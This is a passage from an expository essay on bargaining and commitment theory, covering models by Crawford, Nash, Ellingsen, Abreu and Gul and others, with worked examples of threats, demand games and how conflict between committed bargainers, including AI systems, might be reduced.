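Economists had for decades studied a milder form of this problem, in which bargainers can sometimes break their commitments. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to model Schelling's idea formally. In the model, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time, without knowing how large a penalty they would face for backing down. Each then learns its own penalty but not the other's. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each decides whether to back down.

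Bargainers in this model sometimes fail to agree. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) reports Crawford's more surprising result that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium (where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone) includes some chance of disagreement. Weak commitments therefore don't guarantee agreement.

In a simplified example, two people would split $100 equally, but each can first announce a demand for $80. Each announcement has a 10% chance of trapping the person who made it. Otherwise, that person can back down without penalty. If both are trapped, they get nothing. If only one is trapped, that person gets $80 and the other gets $20. If the other person announces, staying quiet yields $47 on average and announcing yields $49.50. If the other person stays quiet, announcing raises the average from $50 to $53. Both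 therefore announce, so they average $49.50 each instead of $50, and they get nothing 1% of the time. If the chance of being trapped rises to 50%, both still announce, but they average $37.50 each and get nothing a quarter of the time. Staying quiet is the better response to an announcement only when the chance of being trapped is above 60%.

The result changes when both sides know how hard it will be to back down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes a model by Abhinay Muthoo (1996) in which the costs of backing down are known in advance and rise with the size of the concession. If the demands conflict, the Nash solution determines the outcome, taking into account each side's cost of accepting less than it demanded. The model has a single efficient equilibrium, in which nothing is wasted, and a bargainer gets a larger share if its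 cost of conceding rises more steeply.

Dutta gets a similar result when bargainers with conflicting demands can only stand firm or accept the other's offer. If each bargainer faces a penalty of $1 for every dollar it concedes from its original demand, each can end up with anything from a third to two thirds of the total. If the penalty is $3 per dollar for one of them and $1 for the other, the first gets between 60% and 80%.

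Extreme demands fail in this model because they strengthen the other side's commitment. Suppose two bargainers are splitting $100, and each pays a penalty of $1 for each dollar it concedes from its demand. If the first demands $90, the second can demand $50. Accepting the remaining $10 would then leave the second $30 worse off than no deal, because it would pay a $40 penalty. The first would also pay a $40 penalty if it accepted $50, but it would still come out $10 ahead, so it gives in. A threatener that demands nearly everything can make the target's refusal credible in the same way, because the target would keep too little to make conceding worthwhile.

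Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) assumed instead that attempting to commit has a cost. This makes moderate demands a poor choice, as Pei (2025) explains in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose two people divide $100, splitting it equally if neither commits, and that committing costs $5 whatever the demand. Against an uncommitted opponent, committing to $60 leaves $55. Committing to the whole $100 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise staying uncommitted, leaves $77 on average. It also does better than committing to $60 against an opponent who has committed to half or more.

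Each player therefore either demands everything or stays uncommitted. In some equilibria, one player takes the whole $100 and the other yields. In another, both choose at random between the two options. If committing costs $5, each then demands everything 90% of the time, so they collide in 81% of cases and average only $5 each. Lowering the cost to $1 makes both worse off, because they collide in 96% of cases and average only $1 each.

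Pei then has the same two players meet repeatedly. If neither commits, they now divide the money as they did in their last deal, so every concession sets a precedent. When the players are patient and the cost of commitment is small, he finds equilibria in which both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every period. They can't do so in every period, because if one were certain to commit to half, the other could save the cost by staying uncommitted, and the first would then be tempted to demand everything. So each player nearly always demands half, but occasionally demands everything or stays uncommitted.

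Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and the same model has much worse ones. Still, the contrast suggests that a gang collecting protection money every month may settle on a stable demand, while a kidnapper who will never deal with the family again has no precedent to worry about. These models don't quite describe threats, because both bargainers lose something valuable when they fail to agree, while a threatener may lose very little. But uncertainty about how firmly the other side is committed should matter in much the same way, so the hypnotised boss has good reason to send the mayor a video.

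### Commitments with a delay

One way to prevent collisions is to make every commitment provisional at first. In one proposal, agents register their commitments on a system that timestamps them, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

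Suppose two drivers in Chicken, Alice and Bob, both register a commitment to go straight, Bob one second after Alice. The delay is one minute. Bob discovers the clash and submits the decision "cancel mine unless Alice cancels hers." Alice submits "keep." When they open the decisions, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. Without the delay, both would have gone straight and died.

The decisions are sealed to prevent a second race, in which both drivers would rush to prove that they had decided to keep their commitments. Under the proposed rules, anyone who learns another agent's decision too soon can cancel that agent's commitment, so Alice has a strong reason to hide her decision from Bob. The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. If swerving would lower Bob's payoff by 20 and winning would raise Alice's by 10, he can offer to stop, declare her the braver driver and pay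 her 1. He then ends at −1 and she at 11, so both gain if both cancel their plans to go straight. Another rule lets Alice make her cancellation depend on Bob carrying out his offer.

The system works only if agents can't make convincing commitments elsewhere, which is the hardest part to ensure, according to the proposal. An agent could bypass the system by giving its decision to a trusted intermediary and announcing it publicly, or by deliberately crashing now and then to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The system also doesn't prevent extortion. If the crime boss registers before the mayor, the mayor cancels his commitment and pays. Paying is better for the mayor than −100, but he would still have an excellent reason to register as early as possible.

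### Agreements that make conflict less harmful

The parties could also accept that commitments will sometimes conflict, and agree beforehand to limit the damage. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how a game will be played that leave every player at least as well off, whatever would otherwise have happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

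In the standard threat game, the two sides might agree that a threatener who is refused will inflict a harm of 20 instead of 100, while still losing 1 itself. If everyone otherwise behaves as before, the agreement leaves a committed refuser much better off when the threatener misreads it, and the threatener no worse off.

However, the agreement might change how people behave. If the harm is 100, an uncommitted target that sees a 30% chance of it expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it concedes and loses 10. If the harm is 20, the target expects to lose only 6 by refusing, so it refuses, and the threatener misses out on a concession worth 20 to it. A threatener that foresees this will reject the agreement.

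DiGiovanni finds the same problem in Yudkowsky's suggestion for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. When the other side rejects its offer, each bargainer makes a series of offers that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, instead of fighting. The two series eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But an aggressive AI that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because an opponent that no longer fears a fight may demand more.

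The opponent could promise not to demand more than it would have without the agreement, and the target could promise to concede whenever it would have conceded to the original threat. Such promises are hard to verify because someone has to establish what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. They may be easier to make early, before either side knows whether it will make threats or receive them.

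## Why fixed demands settle near half

The simplest model of two committed bargainers is John Nash's demand game. Two people have $100 to divide. Each names a share without knowing the other's, and neither can back down afterward. If the shares add up to $100 or less, each person gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Every exact division of the money is an equilibrium of this game. If one player demands $70, the other's best demand is $30, because $31 would leave both with nothing and $29 would give up a dollar. The best response to a demand of $30 is likewise $70. The same reasoning works for 50–50, 80–20 and 99–1. Other equilibria are wasteful. If both players demand the whole $100, neither can gain by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. In another equilibrium, each player demands $40 two thirds of the time and $60 otherwise. Either demand then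 earns $40 on average, and both players get nothing in one game out of nine.

So commitment alone gives nobody a reason to demand half, but a little uncertainty does. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a single solution to bargaining problems both from general axioms and from a model of negotiation that adds some uncertainty to the demand game. Suppose nobody knows exactly how much there is to divide, so the chance of a clash rises smoothly as the demands grow. If the demands will probably still fit, asking for another dollar gains a player almost $1 on average. But if it also makes a clash two percentage points more likely, that risk costs a player who demands $70 about $1.40, and one who demands $30 only 60 cents. The first player should ask for less and the second for more, until both demand about $50. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, builds another model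 on the same intuition, that whoever has the bigger share loses more if bargaining breaks down and so has less incentive to be tough.

A threat can also be treated as a demand game. When the threatener chooses its demand, any agreement saves the two sides a combined 101, and a demand of 49.5 splits that saving equally. But this result is good for the target only if the threatener is already committed.

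### A penalty for overlapping demands

The demand game is harsh, since two people who demand $51 each lose the whole $100. The April 2025 post with the paperclip story proposed a gentler rule. Each side commits to a demand and lets the other side keep the rest. It destroys anything the other side takes beyond that, plus a further amount equal to a fraction *k* of its own shortfall, which is the gap between what it demanded and what it ends up with.

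Suppose A demands *a* percent and B demands *b* percent, and the two add up to more than 100. If A ends up with *x* and B with *y*, then

*x* = (100 − *b*) − *k*(*b* − *y*)

*y* = (100 − *a*) − *k*(*a* − *x*).

Each result depends on the other because every bit of destruction increases somebody's shortfall, which leads to more destruction. Substituting the second equation into the first and dividing by 1 + *k* gives

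*x* = (100 − *b* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*),

except that a share can't fall below 0. In the post's example, both sides demand 51 and *k* is 1/2. The formula gives (100 − 51 − 25.5)/0.5 = 47. The post gets the same answer step by step, with each side's share falling from 49 to 48, 47.5, 47.25 and so on towards 47.

If *k* is 0, A gets 100 − *b* whenever the demands overlap, however much it asked for, so it loses nothing by demanding more. Suppose A demands 70. If B demands 30, A gets 70. If B demands 50, A gets 50, the same as if it had asked for 50, but B gets 30 instead of 50.

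When *k* is above 0, asking for one more point gains A one point if the demands are compatible and loses it *k*/(1 − *k*) points if they overlap. If *q* is the chance that they are compatible, asking for more raises A's expected score only while *q* is greater than (1 − *q*)*k*/(1 − *k*), which simplifies to *q* > *k*.

| Penalty fraction *k* | A higher demand pays while the chance of compatibility is above | Each side's share if both demand 51 | Each side's share if both demand 60 |
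|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49 | 40 |
| 1/4 | 25% | 48.3 | 33.3 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 47 | 20 |
| 3/4 | 75% | 43 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 90% | 31 | 0 |

A larger *k* discourages greed but makes honest misjudgements more damaging. The post's choice of *k* = 1/2 seems a reasonable compromise, since the two sides together lose three points for every point of overlap.

The rule still doesn't imply a demand of half. With *k* at 1/2, A should keep raising its demand until the demands are as likely to clash as to fit. If A thinks B's demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, A should demand 50. If A thinks the range is 20 to 40, it should demand 70. Two agents who expect a 70–30 split will therefore demand those shares, and neither will have a reason to change. The post's argument assumes that both sides recognise the same fair point. That is plausible when nothing distinguishes them, because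 any argument for giving one side more than half would apply equally to the other.

It is less plausible for Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which had different ideas of fairness and so demanded about $67 and $50 of the same $100. Under the penalty rule with *k* at 1/2, they would end up with about $33 and $17, losing half the money but avoiding a war. The post's author later lost confidence in the rule as a solution to commitment races, but he still thought it could stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster. The algebra supports him as long as *k* isn't close to 1. But few targets could use the rule against a threatener, because they would need to be able to destroy part of what it takes.

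### Obstinate and responsive agents

Every agent in the demand game is committed. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) added uncommitted agents and asked which kind would spread. His obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone they meet. His responsive agents, which he calls "sophisticated", recognise the opponent's strategy and adapt to it, so against someone who always demands 70% they take the remaining 30%. Two responsive agents split equally. Agents meet at random, and strategies that earn more become more common, as they would if people copied whoever was doing well.

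Suppose a share *s* of the population insists on half and everybody else is responsive. Every meeting ends in an equal split, so everyone earns 1/2. A newcomer who always demands nearly everything gets nothing from the agents who insist on half and nearly everything from the responsive ones, so it earns about 1 − *s* on average. This is more than 1/2 if *s* is less than 1/2. The equal split is therefore stable only when more than half of the population insists on it.

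Less greedy newcomers are easier to keep out. If a share *s* of agents insists on half, a newcomer that demands 60% earns 0.6(1 − *s*) on average, which is more than 1/2 only if *s* is less than one in six. Responsive agents take whatever is left, so a newcomer gains nothing from them by demanding less.

According to Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Ellingsen proved that these populations are the only neutrally stable ones. In a neutrally stable population, no rare newcomer can earn more than the agents already there, though some can earn as much.

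A responsive agent earns at least as much as one that insists on half, whoever the opponent is, so commitment doesn't drive responsive agents out. Against someone who demands 60%, the responsive agent gets 40% and the obstinate one gets nothing. Against someone who demands only 20%, the responsive agent gets 80% and the obstinate one gets half. An individual therefore has no reason to insist on half. But a population of only responsive agents has no defence against greedy demands, so responsive agents depend on others being obstinate, much as a threatened target benefits when other targets refuse.

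Responsive agents are probably too compliant in the model. People in experiments sometimes turn down free money, as Torsell notes in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, and many would refuse a share of 1%. If responsive agents refuse anything below 20%, a newcomer can get at most 80% from them, so it earns at most 0.8(1 − *s*). The equal split is then stable as long as more than three eighths of the population insists on half. If responsive agents refuse anything below 40%, that threshold falls to one sixth.

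### When the size of the pie varies

These results assume that everyone knows how much there is to divide. An earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995), emphasises a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. If the amount is uncertain, a fixed demand will sometimes exceed what is available, and responsive agents can avoid the resulting conflict. But their presence also encourages greedy demands. Ellingsen finds that, with enough uncertainty, responsive agents coexist with greedy obstinate ones, and some meetings end in conflict.

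A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two agents are dividing either $60 or $140, with equal probability. Obstinate agents choose how many dollars to demand before they know the total, while responsive agents see both the total and the opponent's demand. The table gives the average earnings of the agent named on the left.

| | Against an agent that demands $60 | Against a responsive agent |
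|---|---|---|
| Agent that demands $60 | $30 | $60 |
| Responsive agent | $40 | $50 |

Demanding $60 is better against a responsive agent, and being responsive is better against an agent that demands $60, so the population settles with half the agents doing each. Everyone then earns $45 on average. No other fixed demand does as well in this population. An agent that insisted on $50, half of the average amount to be divided, would earn only $37.50. A quarter of all meetings are between two agents that demand $60, and half of those have only $60 to divide, so neither side gets anything in one meeting in eight.

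In this example, flexibility would be an advantage even if the amount varied only slightly. Ellingsen's own model seems more favourable to commitment. *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (Khan, 2018) reports that only the agents that insist on half survive when there is some variation in the size of the pie.

Agents could avoid the problem by committing to a proportion instead of an amount. If everyone in the example insisted on half of the total, whatever it was, they would average $50, and a newcomer demanding $60 would average only $30. But this works only if both sides know the total. A blackmailer seldom knows what a secret is worth to the target, and the target has an incentive to understate it.

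### Breakdowns in simulated populations

Even with a pie of fixed size, the equal split is safe only while most agents are obstinate. Ellingsen proved that the population survives a small disturbance. Dawid and Dermietzel tested what happens when small disturbances never stop. They simulated 100 agents that met in random pairs for 50,000 periods and could demand any multiple of 10% of the pie. Each agent occasionally copied the strategy of another agent that had been doing well, but on 1% of these occasions it switched to a random strategy instead.

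When all the strategies were obstinate, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so until the end. This is a little surprising, because the game has many other equilibria. But when Dawid and Dermietzel also allowed the responsive strategy, long periods of equal splits alternated with periods in which agents demanded too much and often got nothing.

In one such run, nearly everyone insisted on half for almost 20,000 periods. Then a few agents became responsive at random, and some others briefly demanded only 20%. The responsive agents took the remaining 80% from them, so other agents copied the responsive strategy. Most bargains still ended in equal splits, so nothing seemed to have changed. At about period 23,000, a few random switches produced agents that demanded everything. These greedy agents could exploit the many responsive ones, so their strategy spread quickly and wiped out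 both the responsive agents and those who insisted on half. The greedy agents then had only each other to bargain with, and average earnings fell almost to zero.

Recovery took almost 10,000 periods. During that time, one group sometimes demanded more than half while another demanded only what was left, and responsive agents did well in this mixture. Their return made greedy demands profitable again, which led to another collapse. Eventually a population that insisted on half emerged, and the equal split returned. If each agent made one bargain a day, the breakdown would have lasted about 27 years.

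Dawid and Dermietzel then varied how many other agents each agent could observe before copying the most successful one. The next table shows how far demands were from half, in percentage points, averaged over all periods and 20 runs.

| When agents reconsider their strategies | Observing 5 agents | Observing 30 agents | Observing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 21.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
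| All together, every 5 periods | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 15.6 | 16.9 | 8.3 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Demands were closer to half when agents could observe more of the population. (The one increase, from 15.6 to 16.9, is small enough to be due to chance.) When everyone reconsidered together every 50 periods, agents that observed five others earned an average of about 30% of the pie, and those that observed everybody earned 46%. The highest possible average was 50%.

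The equal split broke down more often when agents could observe everyone. If one agent became responsive and met another that had just begun to ask for very little, the responsive agent's higher earnings could lead the whole population to copy it, and greedy demands soon followed. But the population also abandoned bad strategies quickly, so it returned to half much sooner. When agents could observe only a few others, a breakdown could last for thousands of periods.

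Frequent copying usually helped too, since it shortened the periods of greed. It did harm when all the agents reconsidered at the same time and could see which agent was most successful. After only five bargains, that agent might just have been lucky in its opponents, but the whole population would copy it.

Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, had found much steadier behaviour in a similar model. Dawid and Dermietzel explain that he used 1,000 agents, made each strategy's share of the population directly proportional to its earnings, and left out random switching. His simulations mostly followed the smooth path that the equations predict, but they settled on the equal split only if enough agents insisted on half at the start. The later simulations suggest that a population can start with enough of these agents and lose them by chance, because insisting on half has no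 advantage when being responsive earns just as much.

The simulations probably exaggerate how badly things go wrong, since their responsive agents will settle for nothing when an opponent demands everything. These agents also recognise every opponent's strategy correctly, whereas a real agent may need to build a reputation for firmness before anyone gives way to it. Still, the path to a breakdown seems realistic. People who have bargained fairly for a long time may stop insisting on fair terms, and nobody would notice until someone took advantage.

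### Responding to past demands

The equal split is more likely to last in other models. In one that the economist Peyton Young published in 1993, members of two groups bargain with each other. Each person looks at a sample of past bargains and makes the demand that would have done best against them, but people occasionally make mistakes. As Dawid and Dermietzel describe Young's result, the equal split becomes the prevailing custom in the long run if both groups see samples of the same size.

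This happens because the side with the larger share gives way more readily. Suppose the custom is 70–30, and some members of the second group mistakenly demand 40. A member of the first group can ask for 60 and be sure of getting it, or keep asking for 70 and sometimes get nothing. Asking for 60 is better once the mistakes make up more than one seventh of the sample. If members of the first group mistakenly demand 80 instead, a member of the second group does better by dropping from 30 to 20 only if the mistakes make up more than a third of the sample. Mistakes therefore push an unequal custom towards the middle more easily than away from it. At 50–50, the threshold is one fifth for both sides.

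Information also gives a group bargaining power in this model. If one group sees samples twice as large, it takes twice as many mistakes to make its members back down, and they end up with two thirds of what is being divided. A threatener that knows about many past cases might do better than a target who has heard of only a few.

The long-run custom also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several kinds and finds that they lead to different solutions, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. These solutions all give each person half when two people in the same position divide money, but they can give different splits when the two differ in what they can gain. In the paper's experiments, people's departures from their best reply depended on the payoffs and appeared partly intentional. This suggests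 that the most likely custom is the egalitarian solution, under which both sides gain the same amount.

Khan allows agents to use many different rules for responding to past demands. He requires only that if everyone in an agent's sample demanded the same share, the agent demands either that share or the remainder. An imitator would demand the same share, and an agent who expected the others to repeat their demands would demand the remainder. Khan proves that the only neutrally stable state is everyone demanding half. If everyone demanded 40%, for example, a newcomer could demand 60% and get it every time.

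Khan's proof offers limited support for the equal split because it requires newcomers to respond to the past too. When everyone else demands half, such a newcomer must also demand half, so Khan never tests the equal split against someone who insists on 90%. That person would get nothing in his model anyway, because the others would keep demanding half, but in Ellingsen's model responsive agents would recognise the newcomer and settle for 10%.

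Much of the disagreement between the models comes from what their agents respond to. Young's and Khan's agents respond to what people have generally demanded, so one greedy agent can't gain much from being committed. Ellingsen's responsive agents respond to their particular opponent, which makes individual commitment valuable and means the equal split depends on a majority that won't change its demand. An uncommitted target that gives in to whatever threat it faces is in the same position as Ellingsen's responsive agents. If it instead decided how much to give up based on what other threateners had demanded, an unusually greedy threatener would get nothing extra from it.

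Khan's definition of stability is also rather strict. Suppose two thirds of the population demand 40% and the rest demand 60%. Everyone earns 40% on average, because the greedier agents reach agreement only two thirds of the time. If one more agent becomes greedy, all the greedy agents earn slightly less than the modest ones, so the original mixture would return if agents copied the more successful strategy. Khan still counts this state as unstable, because the newcomer earns as much as some of the existing agents, and the existing agents no longer all earn the same. So unequal mixtures could last longer than his theorem suggests. Torsell reports that in simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, some starting populations ended in such mixtures, but more ended in the equal split.

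### A dislike of unequal shares

People may also insist on half because they dislike unequal outcomes. Torsell studies whether this preference could survive among selfish people, who care only about their own share. His players divide $10 by demanding $2.50, $5 or $7.50. They learn over repeated games with the same partner, assuming the partner will keep making each demand as often as before. Fair-minded players value their own share less when the outcome is unequal, whichever side it favours. In one version, they subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares, so getting $2.50 while the partner gets $7.50 is worth $1.25 to them.

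Disliking inequality makes fair-minded players more stubborn. Suppose a partner has so far demanded either $5 or $7.50. A selfish player should give in and ask for $2.50 once it thinks a demand for $7.50 is more than 50% likely. A fair-minded player should hold out for $5 until that chance is above about 71%. This dislike works as a partial commitment, like the pride of Schwarz's blackmail victim, because the player can still give in if the partner proves stubborn enough.

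Fair-minded players are also less tempted to demand $7.50 themselves. Torsell finds that they earn more money overall than selfish players and eventually take over the population, under a wide range of assumptions about how successful types spread. Unlike the agents who insist on half in Ellingsen's model, they don't need to start as a majority. But the result depends on players learning about each other over many games, and a target that deals with its threatener only once can't teach it to ask for less.

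## Convincing an opponent that cannot see the commitment

Two people who deal with each other only once can still learn about each other if their dispute lasts long enough. Suppose a man owns the only road to a mine. He closes it and demands a share of the mine's $100 million value to reopen it. While the road is closed, neither he nor the woman who owns the mine earns anything. If she could see from the start that he was committed, they would settle quickly. But she can see only that he hasn't given in yet, and a bluffer would also hold out for a while.

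*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) sets out the standard theory of such standoffs. In its model, each side has a small chance, *z*, of being committed, in which case it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An uncommitted side cares only about how much it gets and how soon. Each bargainer knows whether it is committed but is unsure about the other. An uncommitted bargainer therefore has a reason to imitate a committed one, because an opponent who became convinced would give in. The opponent knows this, so it treats the demand alone as weak evidence of commitment. Holding out is stronger evidence, because an uncommitted bargainer might well have given up by then.

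### How quickly each side gives way

Suppose both sides demand $60 million, and a year's delay makes any payment worth about 10% less to them. The mine owner could concede and get the remaining $40 million today, so waiting costs her about $4 million a year. If the road owner gives in first, she gets $60 million. She therefore breaks even by waiting if there is a 20% chance per year that he gives in, because 20% of the extra $20 million is $4 million.

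More generally, let *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ be the shares that the two sides demand, *r* their common discount rate, and λⱼ the rate at which side *j* gives in. By waiting, side *i* loses the interest on 1 − *a*ⱼ, the share that *j* has left for it. If *j* gives in, *i* gets *a*ᵢ instead, which is better by *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1. The loss and the expected gain are equal when

*r*(1 − *a*ⱼ) = λⱼ(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1), so λⱼ = *r*(1 − *a*ⱼ) / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

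The standoff can continue only if each side gives way at this rate. If the road owner gave way more often, the mine owner would be sure to wait, so he would gain nothing by holding out. If he gave way less often, she would concede immediately. An uncommitted bargainer therefore has to be unpredictable, and just likely enough to give in that the other side is willing to wait.

### Why one side gives way at the start

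Only uncommitted bargainers give in, so the longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be committed. At a concession rate of 20% a year, that likelihood grows by about 22% a year. Suppose the road owner has a 10% chance of being committed and the mine owner has a 5% chance.

| Years without a concession | Chance that the road owner is committed | Chance that the mine owner is committed |
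|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 37% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 50% |

The last row can't be part of an equilibrium. After 11.5 years, the mine owner would be certain that the road owner was committed, so if she was uncommitted she would concede immediately. The road owner would therefore see a 50% chance of her conceding that day, and he would not concede in the period just before it. But then she would gain nothing by waiting through that period, and should concede before it began.

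The sudden concession has to come at the start of the dispute, because the other side would hold out through the days before any later date. The mine owner must therefore give in at once with a probability of 50%. Of the mine owners who don't, 10% are committed. The two sides are then equally likely to be committed, and both become certain of the other's commitment after 11.5 years. They can't both have a positive chance of giving in at the start, because each would rather wait a moment to see whether the other did.

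Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, compare this to a race in which the slower side needs a head start. If *j* is the slower side, it gives in immediately with probability

1 − *z*ⱼ / *z*ᵢ^(λⱼ/λᵢ).

Here both rates are 20%, so the probability is 1 − 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. An uncommitted road owner then gets $50 million on average and an uncommitted mine owner $40 million, because delay wastes some of the money. Half of these disputes end immediately, and half of the rest end within about 21 months. In one dispute in 200, both sides are committed and the road never reopens.

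If the two sides were equally likely to be committed, neither would give in at the start. Each would expect $40 million, no more than it would get by conceding immediately. If they both demanded $80 million, each would expect only $20 million, so the standoff would waste at least 60% of the mine's value. This is true in the model however rare committed bargainers are, as long as those are the only demands anyone can make.

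### Why greedy demands are slow to convince

Suppose that each side has a 5% chance of being committed, but the road owner demands $80 million and the mine owner $60 million. If the mine owner concedes, she gets $20 million, so waiting costs her $2 million a year. She would gain $40 million if he gave in, so she will keep waiting if there is a 5% chance per year that he will. If he concedes, he gets $40 million, so waiting costs him $4 million a year. He would also gain $40 million if she gave in, so he needs a 10% chance per year that she will.

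She therefore gives way at twice his rate, which makes her persistence much more convincing than his. If neither gave in at the start, she would take about 30 years to convince him completely, and he would take about 60 to convince her. To convince her as soon as she convinces him, he has to give in at once with probability 1 − 0.05/0.05^½, about 0.78.

The next table keeps the mine owner's demand at $60 million and varies the road owner's. The averages are for uncommitted bargainers.

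| Road owner's demand | Who gives in at once | Road owner's average | Mine owner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | The demands are compatible | $40 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | Mine owner, 45% of the time | $44.5 million | $50 million |
| $60 million | Neither | $40 million | $40 million |
| $70 million | Road owner, 53% of the time | $40 million | $45.8 million |
| $80 million | Road owner, 78% of the time | $40 million | $51.1 million |
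| $90 million | Road owner, 89% of the time | $40 million | $54.7 million |

The equal-split demand does best for the road owner here. Asking for $90 million instead of $60 million doesn't make him any worse off, but it helps his opponent. Unlike the evolutionary argument for moderate demands, this one doesn't need a population that insists on half. A moderate demand works because the other side loses a lot by refusing it, and so will wait only if the person making it is fairly likely to give in soon. If that person doesn't give in, the other side has evidence that he is committed.

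The advantage of moderation grows as committed bargainers become rarer. If each side's chance of being committed is one in a million, a demand for $50 million makes the mine owner give in at once 94% of the time, and the road owner averages $49.4 million. Both sides start so far from certainty that the race would last a very long time, which gives a small difference in speed longer to compound. Abreu and Gul prove that as the chance of commitment approaches zero, two equally patient bargainers split the money equally and almost without delay, provided some committed bargainers insist on about half.

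Patience matters as much as moderation. In the limit, side *i* gets *r*ⱼ/(*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ) of the total, where *r*ᵢ is its discount rate and *r*ⱼ is the other side's. If the road owner discounts at 5% a year and the mine owner at 10%, the road owner gets two thirds, and at 1% he gets about 91%. This is bad for targets, because threateners often lose little by waiting. A road owner with other income can keep the road closed for years, while the mine owner still has to pay her creditors.

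The model suits threats that cause harm gradually, such as a blockade or a strike. It applies less well to a blackmailer who will publish a secret at noon tomorrow, because the target has no time to learn anything from his persistence.

### Why neither side offers a compromise

The mine owner and the road owner could presumably compromise, but whoever offered to would reveal that they are uncommitted, since a committed bargainer would never change its demand. Levin (2006) writes in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* that revealing this "basically means admitting defeat".

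Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory gives the reasoning. Suppose everyone knows that the mine owner is uncommitted, while the road owner has a 1% chance of being committed. The mine owner will refuse the road owner's demand only if she thinks he may soon give in. Each time he doesn't, she becomes surer that he is committed, so there must be a date by which she would concede. Just before that date, even an uncommitted road owner would hold out, because he would be about to win. She can foresee this, so she should concede a little earlier. Repeating the argument moves her concession back to the beginning. If offers can follow each other quickly, he gets almost everything he demands almost immediately.

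An agent that everyone knows is uncommitted therefore does about as badly as it could. The mine owner could compete again if there were just a 1% chance that she was committed. If everyone knew instead that the road owner was bluffing, he would have to open the road at once on her terms.

Abreu and Gul show that when either side might be committed, almost any form of bargaining becomes the same contest over who gives in first, as long as both sides can make offers often. The details of procedure then no longer matter, whereas they matter a great deal in Ariel Rubinstein's earlier theory. In that theory, if one bargainer's refusals delay the bargaining by two minutes and the other's by one, the first gets half as much as the second, even when both are equally patient.

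The result depends on committed bargainers being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul give the example of a bargainer who always demands a certain amount but would accept 80% of it. An opponent might offer the 80%, which a committed bargainer would take, while an uncommitted one might turn it down and ask for a little more. Compromise offers are then no longer equivalent to surrender, and the details of the bargaining procedure can matter again. Many people who seem immovable would probably accept less than they demand.

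Compromise can also make sense when a conflict depends on changing circumstances instead of on doubts about the opponent. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023), both sides know everything about each other but not how the conflict will develop, and each gives up when conditions become bad enough. Giving away part of the prize can then help a side if it reduces the opponent's incentive to fight by more than its own. Giving away money never does this, but giving away land that the opponent values much more highly may. To tell the two kinds of conflict apart, Gieczewski imagines a price war in which somebody leaks a firm's accounts. If the price war was about reputation, the leak could end it immediately, but if both firms were gambling on the future of the market, the leak would change nothing.

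### Bargainers who choose their own demands

A bargainer can usually pretend to be committed to any of several demands. Suppose 4% of bargainers are committed to demanding $60 million, 1% are committed to demanding $80 million, and the other 95% are uncommitted. If all the uncommitted ones demanded $60 million, anyone who demanded $80 million would certainly be committed, so an uncommitted opponent would give in immediately. Some of the uncommitted bargainers would then switch to $80 million, making that demand less convincing, until the two demands paid equally well.

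In this example, the committed bargainers cannot choose their demands, like an employee sent to a meeting with a fixed figure and no authority to change it. Kambe (1999) assumed instead that everyone starts out uncommitted, chooses a demand, and only then may become bound to it. Fanning and Wolitzky report that the two sides in his model choose demands that add up to exactly the amount available, so they agree at once. If one side has a 10% chance of becoming bound and the other has a 5% chance, the first demands about 57% and the second about 43%.

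The prediction fails if people know that they won't be able to back down and choose their demands accordingly. Sanktjohanser (2022) studies this case in *Optimally Stubborn*, giving the example of a political leader who privately knows that retreating from a public demand would ruin him at home. She finds that when such bargainers are rare, an uncommitted bargainer can get any feasible payoff in equilibrium, and agreement can take any length of time.

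So many outcomes are possible because the choice of demand is now evidence, and people can interpret it in different ways. If everyone believes that only bluffers ask for half, anyone who asks for half will have to give in, and uncommitted bargainers have no reason to be moderate. A greedy demand can likewise succeed if people take it as a sign of firmness. In some equilibria, committed and uncommitted bargainers make different demands, and the committed ones ask for less. They have more reason to avoid a clash, because two committed bargainers who make incompatible demands will never agree and will both get nothing.

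This seriously weakens the argument for moderate demands. A threatener that deliberately binds itself also chooses what to bind itself to, which is closer to Sanktjohanser's assumption than to Abreu and Gul's. The argument is more convincing where both sides already agree on which demands people tend to be stubborn about.

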